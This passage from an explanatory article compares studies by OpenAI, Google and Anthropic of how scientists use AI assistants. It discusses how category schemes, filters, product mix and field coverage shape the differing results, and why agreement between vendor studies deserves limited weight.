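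| Unit | Message, averaged over scientists | Interaction | Session | Query | One described task |
| Leading uses | Reading, writing | Analysis, coding, manuscripts | Data analysis, writing | Literature only | Programming only |
| Time saved | Estimated ratio of 1.9 | Estimated at nearly 7 hours a week | Modeled, not measured | Not measured | Not compared here |
| Main limit | Members applied for access | Frequent users may be overrepresented | Language models produced most of the key measures | No view of other work | Accounts rely on memory |

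### Why does analysis lead in one study and reading in another?

Data analysis is the most common use in both Claude products. In Gemini, data analysis and modeling reportedly account for 42% of scientists' interactions. In OpenAI's study, reading and writing lead, at 27.7% and 26.9%. The way the studies categorize uses could alone produce much of this difference, so it doesn't establish that scientists go to ChatGPT to read and to its competitors to analyze data.

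Both sources show heavy use for writing, which makes up 32.0% of ordinary Claude sessions, an even higher share than its share of messages at OpenAI. The results differ on reading and analysis, but OpenAI splits technical work between "research software" and "analysis of evidence and theory". When an oceanographer asks for a script that fits a curve to temperature data, OpenAI may label the request as software and Anthropic as data analysis. OpenAI's six categories other than reading and writing add up to 45.4%. If software and analysis account for more than 27.7 points of that, merging them would make analysis the largest category at OpenAI too.

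Filters can also remove requests about reading. Codreanu and colleagues discarded educational interactions at the start, which could exclude a biologist's question about how a statistical test works because it looks educational. OpenAI knew the biologist was a scientist, so it could count the question as knowledge acquisition. Suppose 30 of 100 requests concern reading and 30 concern analysis. If the filter removes half of the reading requests and nothing else, reading falls to 18% of the remaining requests and analysis rises to 35%, even though usage is the same.

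The mix of products also affects the results. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions involving analysis is 14 percentage points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary Claude. OpenAI's averages combine ChatGPT with Codex, but a scientist who mostly uses ChatGPT will make mostly chat-like requests. Google's sample includes requests sent through its programming interface, where one laboratory's script can send thousands about a dataset overnight. Anthropic excluded such automated requests from Claude Code, which would keep a single script from dominating its figures.

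The studies also cover different users. The scientists in OpenAI's study work in seven fields, with no separate categories for medicine or the social sciences. Anthropic's study covers 34 fields, and the social sciences had many sessions relative to their number of researchers. This difference may matter because an economist with survey data has more to analyze than a mathematician working on a proof.

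Scientists may well behave differently with different assistants, but it makes sense to ask this only after considering the points above. The same person could read papers with ChatGPT and clean data with Claude Code, and each company would have data on only one of those tasks. The products would then have different uses even if all scientists worked in the same way.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could settle part of this by each running their classifiers on the same few thousand donated conversations and publishing the labels. Ai2's public queries would be a start for separating reading from writing, but too few of them involve data analysis to settle the main disagreement.

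### How much weight does the agreement deserve?

Studies with quite different methods share several findings. Writing is a major use in OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's data. OpenAI's and Google's surveys both find that checking AI output takes time. Google's participants report that physical work limits what AI can speed up, and the same limit appears in Anthropic's model. Scientists also use AI for ideas, but ideation is a small share of Claude sessions, and OpenAI's study counted anyone who sent at least three messages in five weeks as a user.

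OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell the tools they studied, so their studies are less independent than three separate studies would normally be. Their agreement is most convincing on checking and laboratory bottlenecks, because those findings don't help to sell subscriptions. It is weakest on time savings, because both estimates come from people judging their own speed. Regular users are also probably overrepresented in both surveys, and agreement between the surveys doesn't remove that shared bias.

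Outside researchers have started to get somewhat more access to usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use and analyzed the results. Anthropic still collected the data and gave the groups only aggregates. The company acknowledges that the usage analyses laboratories publish often answer the laboratories' own questions rather than those of other researchers.
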